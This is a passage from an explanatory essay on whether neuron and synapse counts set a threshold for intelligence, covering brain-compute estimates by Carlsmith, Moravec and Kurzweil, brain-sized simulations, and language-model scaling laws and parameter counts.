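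These cases lower the possible minimum but do not rule one out. To find one, researchers need to study people well below the normal range. The adults with one working hemisphere may have had only about 5 billion cortical neurons, and some had near-average IQs, which is evidence against a minimum of 10 billion. People with microcephaly, whose brains are abnormally small, often have intellectual disabilities. That is consistent with a minimum, but the disorders that cause microcephaly can also disrupt how neurons develop and connect.

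### Having the count without the ability

A single system that has the threshold number of synapses but lacks the ability is enough to refute the threshold claim, no matter how much healthy adults vary.

Young children are the most familiar counterexample. Newborns have about as many neocortical neurons as adults, and toddlers can have more synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* cites an estimate of 1,000 trillion synapses at age three, compared with 100 to 500 trillion in adults. The real difference is probably much smaller, but a child with only as many synapses as an adult would still be a counterexample. African elephants are a counterexample for the total number of neurons, since they have three times as many as people.

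These examples refute a threshold for adult human abilities, but not one for intelligence of any kind. A three-year-old can hold a conversation and an elephant can cooperate with a partner, so both are intelligent in an ordinary sense.

An untrained artificial network avoids this problem. It has exactly as many parameters as it will have after training, but their values are random and it has not yet acquired the ability to do any of the tasks it will later learn. A person under general anaesthetic is a less decisive example. She has the same neurons and synapses as an hour earlier and cannot answer questions, but a defender could say that she still has her abilities and is temporarily unable to use them.

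A defender of the threshold could also require the system to have learned. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* quotes an explanation of this kind, in which a network needs both many adjustable parts and a process that tries variations and selects among them. On that view, the number of parts limits what a system can learn, and the process determines what it learns within that limit.

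This leaves a much weaker claim, that at least one arrangement of a given number of parts is intelligent. The claim is true for about 150 trillion neocortical synapses, because working human brains have that many, and neither newborns nor untrained networks count against it. In a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asks a related question about how much computing power would be enough, in principle, for a machine to perform any mental task that the brain can. A computer with that much power would still need the right software.

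## How is a synapse count converted into an estimate of computing power?

The usual method is to multiply the number of synapses by how often each one receives a signal, and then by the amount of arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce each signal's effect. Carlsmith (2020) used this method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* to estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would be enough to match what a brain can do. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying 3.2 by 1.5, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The range runs from 10 trillion operations per second to 10,000 times as many.

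Brain-equivalence estimates like these are estimates of how much computing power or memory a machine needs to do what a human brain does. Differences in neuron number among healthy people change these estimates by a factor of only about two.

### Synapses, signals and arithmetic

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. His main calculation has three factors:

computing power = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

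| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per signal | 1 | 100 |
| Result in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Textbooks commonly give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying that by roughly 100 billion neurons gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. The real total is probably nearer the lower figure, because the neocortex has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses and most neurons elsewhere in the brain receive very few inputs.

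The signal rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. These may overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith relies mainly on energy use. Every pulse uses energy, and in 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex's energy supply could support an average of 0.16 pulses per neuron per second. A rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and a rate of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

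The third factor is the work a computer must do each time a signal arrives. In the simplest model, a signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. The computer only has to add that amount to a running total, which takes one FLOP. In a real synapse, the effect of a signal builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and in 2010 Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to reproduce this. He added at least 10 more for learning, because synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience. The high figure of 100 covers both and leaves some room for other processes.

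A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. This matches the range for synapses, even though the brain has far fewer neurons, because many models update every neuron at least 1,000 times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. He expects the brain's other forms of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the space between cells, to add little, mostly because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

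Carlsmith explains that he started from one FLOP per signal and then looked at what a budget up to 100 times larger would cover, so the two matching ranges do not confirm each other.

### How much arithmetic does one neuron need?

The largest disagreement is about how much detail a model of a neuron must include. The choice of model can change the estimate by a factor of 100 million or more:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
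|---|---|---|
| Simple rule from artificial networks, applied 100 times a second | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many firing patterns with two equations | 13,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a simulated rat neuron | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

The last row uses the network that Beniaguev, Segev and London needed to predict a neuron's pulses to the millisecond. Carlsmith gave the result little weight because he thought a smaller network might do the same job, and a machine might not need to predict every pulse so precisely. He also pointed out that something can take a powerful computer to predict without being a powerful computer itself. Forecasters use a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, for example, but a hurricane cannot do a supercomputer's other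 work. Beniaguev's team proposed teaching a living neuron to recognize handwritten digits as a direct test. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn this.

The first of those doubts was justified, because Spieler and colleagues' later model needed only about 8,000 parameters. If the model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, it needs roughly 16 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is about a thousandth of the earlier figure but still above Carlsmith's range. This estimate may be too low for humans, because Aizenbud and colleagues found in 2026 that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons.

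Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time and now heads the AI company Anthropic, suggested why modeling dendrites might add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and that adding an input takes one FLOP while applying a rule to a sum takes 10. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP to add up all the inputs and apply one rule. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own rule, the branches need 1,100 FLOP and combining their results takes another 20. The total of 1,120 is only 11 percent higher, even though the branched neuron can respond to its inputs in more complicated ways.

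This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the model processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's main calculation requires less computation because it counts only the moments when a signal arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives, they could raise the computing power required a hundredfold or more. Updating every synapse every millisecond would take 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

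Experts still disagree about how much detail a brain model needs. At a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains, participants in an informal poll favoured levels of detail that would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Many of the experts Carlsmith interviewed expected much simpler models to be enough. Neither group was a representative sample, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his interviewees may have leaned towards low figures.

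Counting parts can also produce a large overestimate. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, an AI chip that has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle, which gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times fewer, because most of its transistors do small parts of a larger operation.

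Similarly, a model of the brain might not need to represent each neuron separately. In 2017, Wärnberg and Kumar suggested that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons may follow only about ten independent patterns. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) found the arguments for smaller figures stronger than those for larger ones. The chip example supports his view, but nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a model could leave out.

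### Kurzweil's connections and Moravec's retina

Earlier writers used much simpler calculations to predict when computers would match people. In 1999, Ray Kurzweil multiplied neurons, connections and rate:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil's method resembles Carlsmith's but assumes a higher signal rate. He uses the same number of synapses as Carlsmith's low estimate and one calculation per signal. He later explained, in a 2005 book, that a connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, which would allow 200 signals a second. That is closer to a maximum than an average. At 0.1 to 1 signals a second, his calculation would give only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second. In the same book, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover complicated effects in dendrites, which raised his estimate to 10¹⁹.

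The roboticist Hans Moravec began with a task the brain performs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared computer vision programs with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of an image, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take:

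1 million patches × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

The retina part of this calculation does not require a count of neurons or synapses. It depends on how much computing a machine needs to do a similar job, so it avoids the problem of deciding which details of a neuron matter. But scaling up from the retina to the brain brings quantity back in. In an earlier calculation, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got only 10¹³. Carlsmith shows how much the choice matters:

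| Basis for scaling up | Brain compared with retina | Calculations per second for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million times | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

Even the weight of the retina is in dispute. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams.

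Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear and adjust to bright or dim light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use far more computing than Moravec estimated, about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one whole retina. Scaling those figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher estimate, because researchers had not shown that the networks needed to be so large. The networks' figures may therefore be too high, though Moravec's is probably too low for everything the retina does.

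### Vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith calls his main approach the mechanistic method and Moravec's the functional method. He also applied the functional method to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match that speed. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith multiplied this by 100 because people recognize objects more reliably than the program and in more varied conditions. He then assumed that the task uses 1 percent of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the whole brain's. Dividing by the whole-brain share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He describes several of these inputs as made up, so the agreement with his main range is only weak support for it.

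The limit method uses physics to look for an upper bound. Erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. That assumption could be false, because a system can in principle do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. But the brain seems far too wasteful to work that way, since a single pulse in the cortex releases more than 10 billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit.

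The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treated each signal crossing a synapse as one step through a network, and found that supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every step they can make per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This result uses the same estimate of signals crossing synapses as the synapse calculation, so it is not an independent check. A different comparison based on Christiano's rough figures for how much information the brain moves suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

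After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These probabilities are his personal judgements, not the results of a formula. They also don't establish the minimum computing power needed, just as a bridge built with 100,000 bricks might have needed far fewer with a better design.

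### How much memory do the synapses provide?

We can also estimate memory capacity from a synapse count if we know how many different strengths a synapse can have. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues examined synapses in the hippocampus of rats. They looked for cases where the same two neurons formed two synapses on one dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals, so any difference in their size showed how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size. The differences were small enough for the team to distinguish at least 26 sizes across the full range. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information.

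Applying that figure to the 150 trillion synapses of the human neocortex gives:

150 trillion × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 88 trillion bytes, or 88 terabytes

The result depends heavily on the number of bits per synapse. Carlsmith lists other estimates ranging from about 0.25 to 5 bits, which would give 5 to 94 terabytes. The result also relies on the assumption that synapses in the human neocortex resemble those in a rat's hippocampus.

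Memory could be harder to supply than computing speed. Ten V100 chips together perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but each holds only about 30 gigabytes. Storing 88 terabytes would take about 2,900 chips.

The 88 terabytes measure capacity, not what a person knows. Randomly shuffling the strengths of all a woman's synapses would leave her neocortex with the same capacity but erase nearly everything she had learned.

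Many synapses may store a single memory together, and many others help with tasks such as seeing or moving, so each synapse doesn't hold a separate piece of knowledge. The figure also leaves out which neurons each synapse connects. Naming one neuron out of 20 billion takes about 34 bits, so a full list of these connections could take far more space than a list of synapse strengths.

### What the differences between people change

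To carry the range of the Danish neuron counts through the calculation, suppose that the people with the lowest and highest counts both have 7,000 synapses per neuron, that each synapse receives one signal a second and that each signal takes 10 FLOP:

14.7 billion × 7,000 × 1 × 10 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

32.0 billion × 7,000 × 1 × 10 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

The second result is about 2.2 times the first, exactly the ratio between the two neuron counts. Changing the other assumptions has a much larger effect:

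| Source of the difference | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Neurons in different healthy people | 2.2 times |
| Synapses per neuron, 1,000 to 10,000 | 10 times |
| Signals per second, 0.1 to 1 | 10 times |
| FLOP per signal, 1 to 100 | 100 times |
| The last three together | 10,000 times |

The effect of neuron number could be smaller still if people with fewer neurons have more synapses per neuron, but nobody has counted both in a large group. Carlsmith treats all human brains as roughly alike at this level of precision. This is reasonable because the method is too imprecise to distinguish 10¹³ from 10¹⁷, let alone usefully compare two people.

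Variation among people is therefore a poor objection to brain-equivalence estimates. Finding that one brain would need twice as much computing power is no reason to doubt that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for an average brain. A more serious limitation is that the estimates cover only the hardware.

### Hardware without a program

The formula doesn't account for what a brain has learned. A toddler and an adult with the same number of synapses, receiving signals at the same rate, would get the same estimate, and shuffling the strengths of the adult's synapses wouldn't change it.

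When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000, so ten of them could supply his preferred 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of his range. If his estimate was right, computers fast enough to match a person already existed, but, as he acknowledges, nobody had a program that would make them do so.

Another example is the tiny worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them all would take only about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, far less than one V100 provides. Yet according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulation by 2020 that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. To write the program, researchers also need to know how strongly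 each connection acts and how each neuron responds, which the map does not show.

Artificial networks get their programs through training, which usually takes far more computing than running the finished network. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, as much as classifying a billion pictures. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day almost 1,400 years. A computer just fast enough to run such a program at a human pace would be far too slow to train it.

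## Do larger counts make artificial networks more capable?

Larger artificial networks usually perform better if their developers also train them on enough data, but extra size does nothing without training. Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, and none of them could hold a conversation or solve a puzzle. Developers have also found ways to get the same test scores from much smaller networks, although storing more facts still seems to require more parameters.

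### Simulations the size of a brain

The table lists four large simulations of neurons that signal each other with brief pulses, as real neurons do. For comparison, the human neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses.

| Simulation | Computer | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | Cluster of 27 processors | 100 billion | nearly 1,000 trillion |
| IBM, 2012 | Sequoia, United States | 530 billion | 137 trillion |
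| NEST GPU, 2025 | Part of Leonardo, Italy | 230 million | 2.6 trillion |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, China | 86 billion | 100 trillion |

Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician who studies the brain, modelled a sheet of cortex 30 centimetres square and the thalamus, which relays signals to it. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* reproduces his account of the project. The model produced rhythms like those recorded in real brains, as well as moving clusters of active and quiet neurons. One second of activity took 50 days to compute, so the model ran 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

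According to *large brain simulations*, Izhikevich's model could not have learned anything either, because its synapses did not change with experience. Its main use was to show how much computing a model of that size requires.

IBM's simulation was much faster. In *10¹⁴*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) report that it ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so the half second of activity they simulated took about 13 minutes. The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain but only about 260 synapses per neuron, and it was laid out according to a map of connections in the macaque brain. The team was testing the design of a low-power computer chip, and the American military research agency DARPA had set a target of 10¹⁴ synapses. The team reported running times and message counts, and stated that it had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain.

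The German supercomputer JUPITER may be able to hold a network with as many neurons as the human cortex. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has room for 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. This is a projection, although Futurism reported it as already demonstrated. The largest network the team ran had about 1 percent as many neurons, connected at random, and it ran on another supercomputer, Leonardo. To estimate how much memory larger networks would need, the team had a few processors build their share of a larger network without the rest of it. No signals passed through these partial networks.

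Markus Diesmann, a member of the team, told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones. That may be true of their patterns of activity, but the team's published tests measured computing speed and memory use, not mental ability.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) has reached the full human count. The team used brain scans to decide how many neurons to place in each region and how densely to connect the regions. Their program performed 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, more than the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a brain. The main computation took about 49 minutes, but the team does not report how much brain activity that covered. The simulation produced one firing pattern meant to resemble a healthy brain at rest and another meant to resemble epilepsy.

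The strengths of CerebroSim's synapses are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and they never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because biologists do not yet know enough about how synapses change across the whole brain. In a smaller test, the team saved nearly four fifths of the memory by generating a neuron's connections again from the same random seed whenever it fired, instead of storing them. This method would not work for a person's synapses, because their strengths depend on what the person has learned.

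Simulations like these have other uses. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Scientists can use it to study how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention. The model is far smaller than CerebroSim, but its neurons are more detailed.

The brain-sized simulations are imperfect evidence against the threshold claim. They covered only half a second, which is too short for even a person to answer a question, and a defender of the claim could say that the simulated neurons were too simple to count. But nothing in the networks' random or fixed connections encoded any language or arithmetic, so running them for longer would probably not have helped.

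### A system for training 174 trillion parameters

In 2022, Chinese researchers presented BaGuaLu, software that trains very large artificial networks on a Sunway supercomputer rather than simulating neurons. Ma and Zhai report that it trained models with 14.5 trillion parameters at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and can train models with 174 trillion, a number that "rivals the number of synapses in a human brain".

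The larger figure describes the size of model the system can fit and run, not what a finished model of that size could do. To make a model useful, developers have to train it for long enough, on enough data, for its parameters to reach good values.

### The same network before and after training

Language models provide a cleaner test of the threshold claim, because researchers can compare the same network before and after training. A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before training, its parameters are random numbers. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the untrained model gives each one a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000, whatever the text, so after "The capital of France is" it is about as likely to produce "table" as "Paris".

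In training, the computer runs the model on a passage, compares the predictions with the tokens that follow, and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then changes all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model gives "Paris" a high probability, with the same number of parameters as at the start.

Networks with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in capability. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models. It published 154 copies of each model saved during training, starting with the untrained version, whose parameters are random. Every copy of the largest model has 12 billion parameters, but the earliest produces gibberish and the latest writes fluent sentences. Shuffling the latest copy's parameters would make it produce gibberish again.

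So 12 billion parameters do not guarantee fluent writing, and neither does any other number. Size still matters, because a network with only 100 parameters could never write fluently, however long it was trained.

### The scaling law of 2020

The best evidence for the importance of size comes from experiments in which researchers trained many networks of different sizes. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. They measured each model's error as its loss:

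loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. When data and computing were ample, the loss fell smoothly as the number of parameters, *N*, increased:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ *N*)^0.076

Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of 5 percent. A loss of 2.5 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 8.2 percent. Doubling the size of that model lowers the loss to 2.37 and raises the probability to 9.3 percent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

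Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of a network made little difference. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower ones. This is the closest AI research comes to justifying a count of parts that ignores their arrangement. But the finding applies only to transformers, a design in which the developers have already chosen how information flows between layers, and all of the networks had been trained.

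Small reductions in loss can add up to new abilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, came in eight sizes. After seeing a few examples of two-digit addition, the version with 175 billion parameters answered essentially all new sums correctly, while the version with 13 billion was right only about half the time. All eight versions were trained on the same data, so the larger model's advantage came from its size and the extra computing that goes with it.

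### How Chinchilla beat a model four times its size

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times as much computing power should give the model 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers therefore built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested this advice by training more than 400 models. They concluded that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate.

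They then trained a model called Chinchilla with roughly the same computing budget as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a smaller model can process more text for the same cost:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Computing used | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
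| Score on MMLU | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, and on most of the other tests DeepMind tried. Gopher has more parameters, so a larger count is not enough by itself to make a network more capable.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the relationship with a formula in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens:

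loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and the loss added by having too little data. For Gopher, they are 0.05 and 0.25. Making Gopher infinitely large would have removed only the 0.05, leaving a loss of 1.94, about the same as Chinchilla's.

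That calculation depends on the numbers in the formula. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, found that the published numbers did not fit DeepMind's own data well. By their corrected formula, Gopher could have matched Chinchilla without more text, but only with about 2.2 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as Chinchilla. Size and data can substitute for each other to some extent, but increasing only one of them brings smaller and smaller gains.

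Chinchilla's training used 20 tokens for each parameter. At that ratio, a model of BaGuaLu's maximum size, 174 trillion parameters, would need about 3.5 quadrillion tokens. If it used every parameter for every token, training it at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take more than 100,000 years. Designs that use only part of the network at a time would need much less computing, but they would still need a great deal of text.

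Developers have since trained small models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### Do abilities appear at a particular size?

A sudden jump in ability at a certain number of parameters would seem to support the idea of a threshold. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. They called such abilities emergent.

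Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. The ability seems to appear suddenly when researchers score only whole answers, even though accuracy on each digit improves gradually.

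This explanation removes much of the reason to think that something special happens inside the network at that size. The jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little benefit from four correct digits.

Better training has also lowered the size at which an ability appears. In 2022, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved about 57 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Two years later, Llama 3 solved about 80 percent with 8 billion parameters, less than one-sixtieth as many.

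### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) proposes a way to measure this kind of progress. The researchers, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, first trained a series of reference models to establish how performance depends on size when the training method stays the same. They then asked how large a reference model would have to be to match a given new model:

capability density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the new model has

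If a model with 3 billion parameters performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2. The team found that the highest density among open models had doubled about every 3.3 months since 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a given model a year later with about a twelfth of the parameters.

The trend is less firm than the word "law" suggests. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) notes that it was fitted to 29 open models and that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. Questions from popular tests can also end up in training data, so some of the improvement may come from models having already seen the answers.

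A comparison over a longer period suggests slower progress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites the widespread observation that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold improvement, whereas doubling every 3.3 months for three years would give an improvement of nearly 2,000 times. The observation is a rule of thumb, not a measurement of two particular models, and the real improvement may be larger. In 2025, for example, Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored about 77 percent on MMLU, compared with 69 percent for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 2023.

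Even a tenfold improvement in three years makes it hard to infer ability from a parameter count, because the newer model does at least as well on the test with a tenth of the parameters. The gains came from better data, longer training, improved designs and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Small models have not made large ones unnecessary, since a developer often needs a large model to distill from.

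### Facts take up space

Li argues that the densing law holds for skills but not for factual knowledge. The method for adding two numbers works for any pair, so a network can use the same parameters for every sum. But it has to store the year a particular museum opened, because nobody can work that out from other facts.

Storing a fact takes a minimum number of bits, which better training cannot reduce. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, recording the right year takes log₂ 500, or about 9, bits. Experiments suggest that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so that date would take up the capacity of two to five parameters.

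To test the idea, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. The easiest are about famous places and people, and some of the hardest are about the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. Li put them to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, made by 19 developers. The proportion of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 percent of the variance in scores.

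Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones did not store noticeably more facts for their size. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, which was not significantly different from zero. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points.

One step in Li's method may make the link with size look stronger than it is. Li dropped questions that a less capable model in a reference group answered correctly and a more capable one answered wrongly. More capable models are often larger, so this removed some of the evidence against a steady increase with size. The step is unlikely to have produced the whole trend, which covers dozens of models outside that group.

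These results are the strongest recent evidence that counts matter. A larger model can store more facts, and Chittka similarly compares larger animal brains to bigger hard drives. But a fact still has to appear in the training data, usually many times, before the model learns it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders cannot check directly how far these relationships hold for the most capable models. Li used the questions to estimate the sizes of closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that several may have more parameters than the largest open model. The estimates are very rough, typically ranging from a third of the central figure to three times that figure. Some models also refuse to answer questions about people, which makes their estimates too low.

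### How far does a parameter resemble a synapse?

The comparison between parameters and synapses has a sensible basis. Most parameters set how strongly one unit in a network affects another, much as the strength of a synapse sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Learning changes both, and they store much of what the system has learned.

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin showed that they could remove 80 to 90 percent of the parameters from some small image-recognition networks without making them less accurate. The smaller networks could also learn the task from scratch if their remaining parameters started from the values they had before training, but they learned less well from new random values. A large network may therefore be useful partly because it contains many possible starting points for training. Children's brains also produce more synapses than they keep, though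 nobody has shown that they do so for the same reason.

Parameters and synapses are too different to count as equivalent. A parameter is a single number that acts instantly, while the effect of a synapse takes time and depends on activity at nearby synapses. A synapse can also disappear or grow in a new place, whereas the connections in most artificial networks stay where the developer put them.

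An artificial network can use one parameter in many places, so its parameter count can understate how many connections it has. Many image-recognition programs detect edges by applying a filter of 3 × 3 parameters at every point in the picture. In an image of 224 × 224 points, those 9 parameters set the strengths of about 450,000 connections. The brain cannot copy the strength of one synapse to another part of the visual field, so it needs separate synapses for each location.

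Some large language models use a mixture-of-experts design, which has many separate parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model can have a trillion parameters but use perhaps a twentieth of them at a time. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use, explaining 67 percent of the variance compared with 41 percent. The number in use matters more for the amount of computing, so even within artificial networks, the best count depends on what we want to predict.

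One possible way to compare parameters with synapses is to count the parameters an artificial network uses to imitate a neuron, but the ratio varies widely between networks. Beniaguev and colleagues simulated a rat neuron with 1,278 synapses, and their artificial network used nearly 8,000 parameters for each synapse. Spieler and colleagues' later model of the same neuron used about 6 per synapse.

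Comparing performance suggests a very different ratio of parameters to synapses. The largest open model in Li's study has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 1 percent of the number of synapses in a human neocortex, yet models of this kind can answer factual questions on more subjects than any one person could. If a parameter were equivalent to a synapse, broad factual knowledge would require far fewer synapses than a brain has. This is partly because most of these models do not have to control a body or process what two eyes see. They also learn from far more text. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Llama 3 trained on about 150,000 times as many tokens.

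## How have forecasts based on brain counts fared?

Forecasters who started from brain size have predicted computer speeds fairly well but have been less accurate about when intelligent machines would arrive. The most detailed of these forecasts, from 2020, gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that would transform the world. That now looks too late, mainly because training methods improved much faster than the forecast assumed.

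### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

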